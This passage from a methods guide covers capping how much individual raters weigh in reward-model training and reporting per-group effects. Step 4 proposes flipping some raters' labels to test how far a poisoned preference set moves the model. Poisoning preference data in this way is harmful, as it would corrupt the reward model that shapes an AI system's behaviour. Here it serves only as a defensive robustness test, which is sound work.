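4. Train the reward model again at several caps, including no cap. Repeat each run with different random seeds, so that ordinary variation between runs doesn't look like an effect of the cap. Compare the predictions on comparisons that trusted members of S have labelled, and report them separately from the overall accuracy, because S is too small to affect the overall figure much. To measure protection as well as cost, flip the labels of a few raters in S and see how far each version moves. The uncapped model should not serve as the correct answer, since it may contain the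 largest effect of an attack.

5. Publish what each group lost. For S, the developer could report a target of 10%, a final share of 6%, and a shift of 1.6 points on a comparison where S and the others differ by 40 points. *Methodology of the Discrimination in the United States survey* does something similar. It warns that trimmed data no longer match the population benchmarks, and reports that trimming changed nearly all of the main results by less than 1% and none by more than 3%. A developer should give these figures for each stratum, because an average over the whole pool would hide a large change in a small group.
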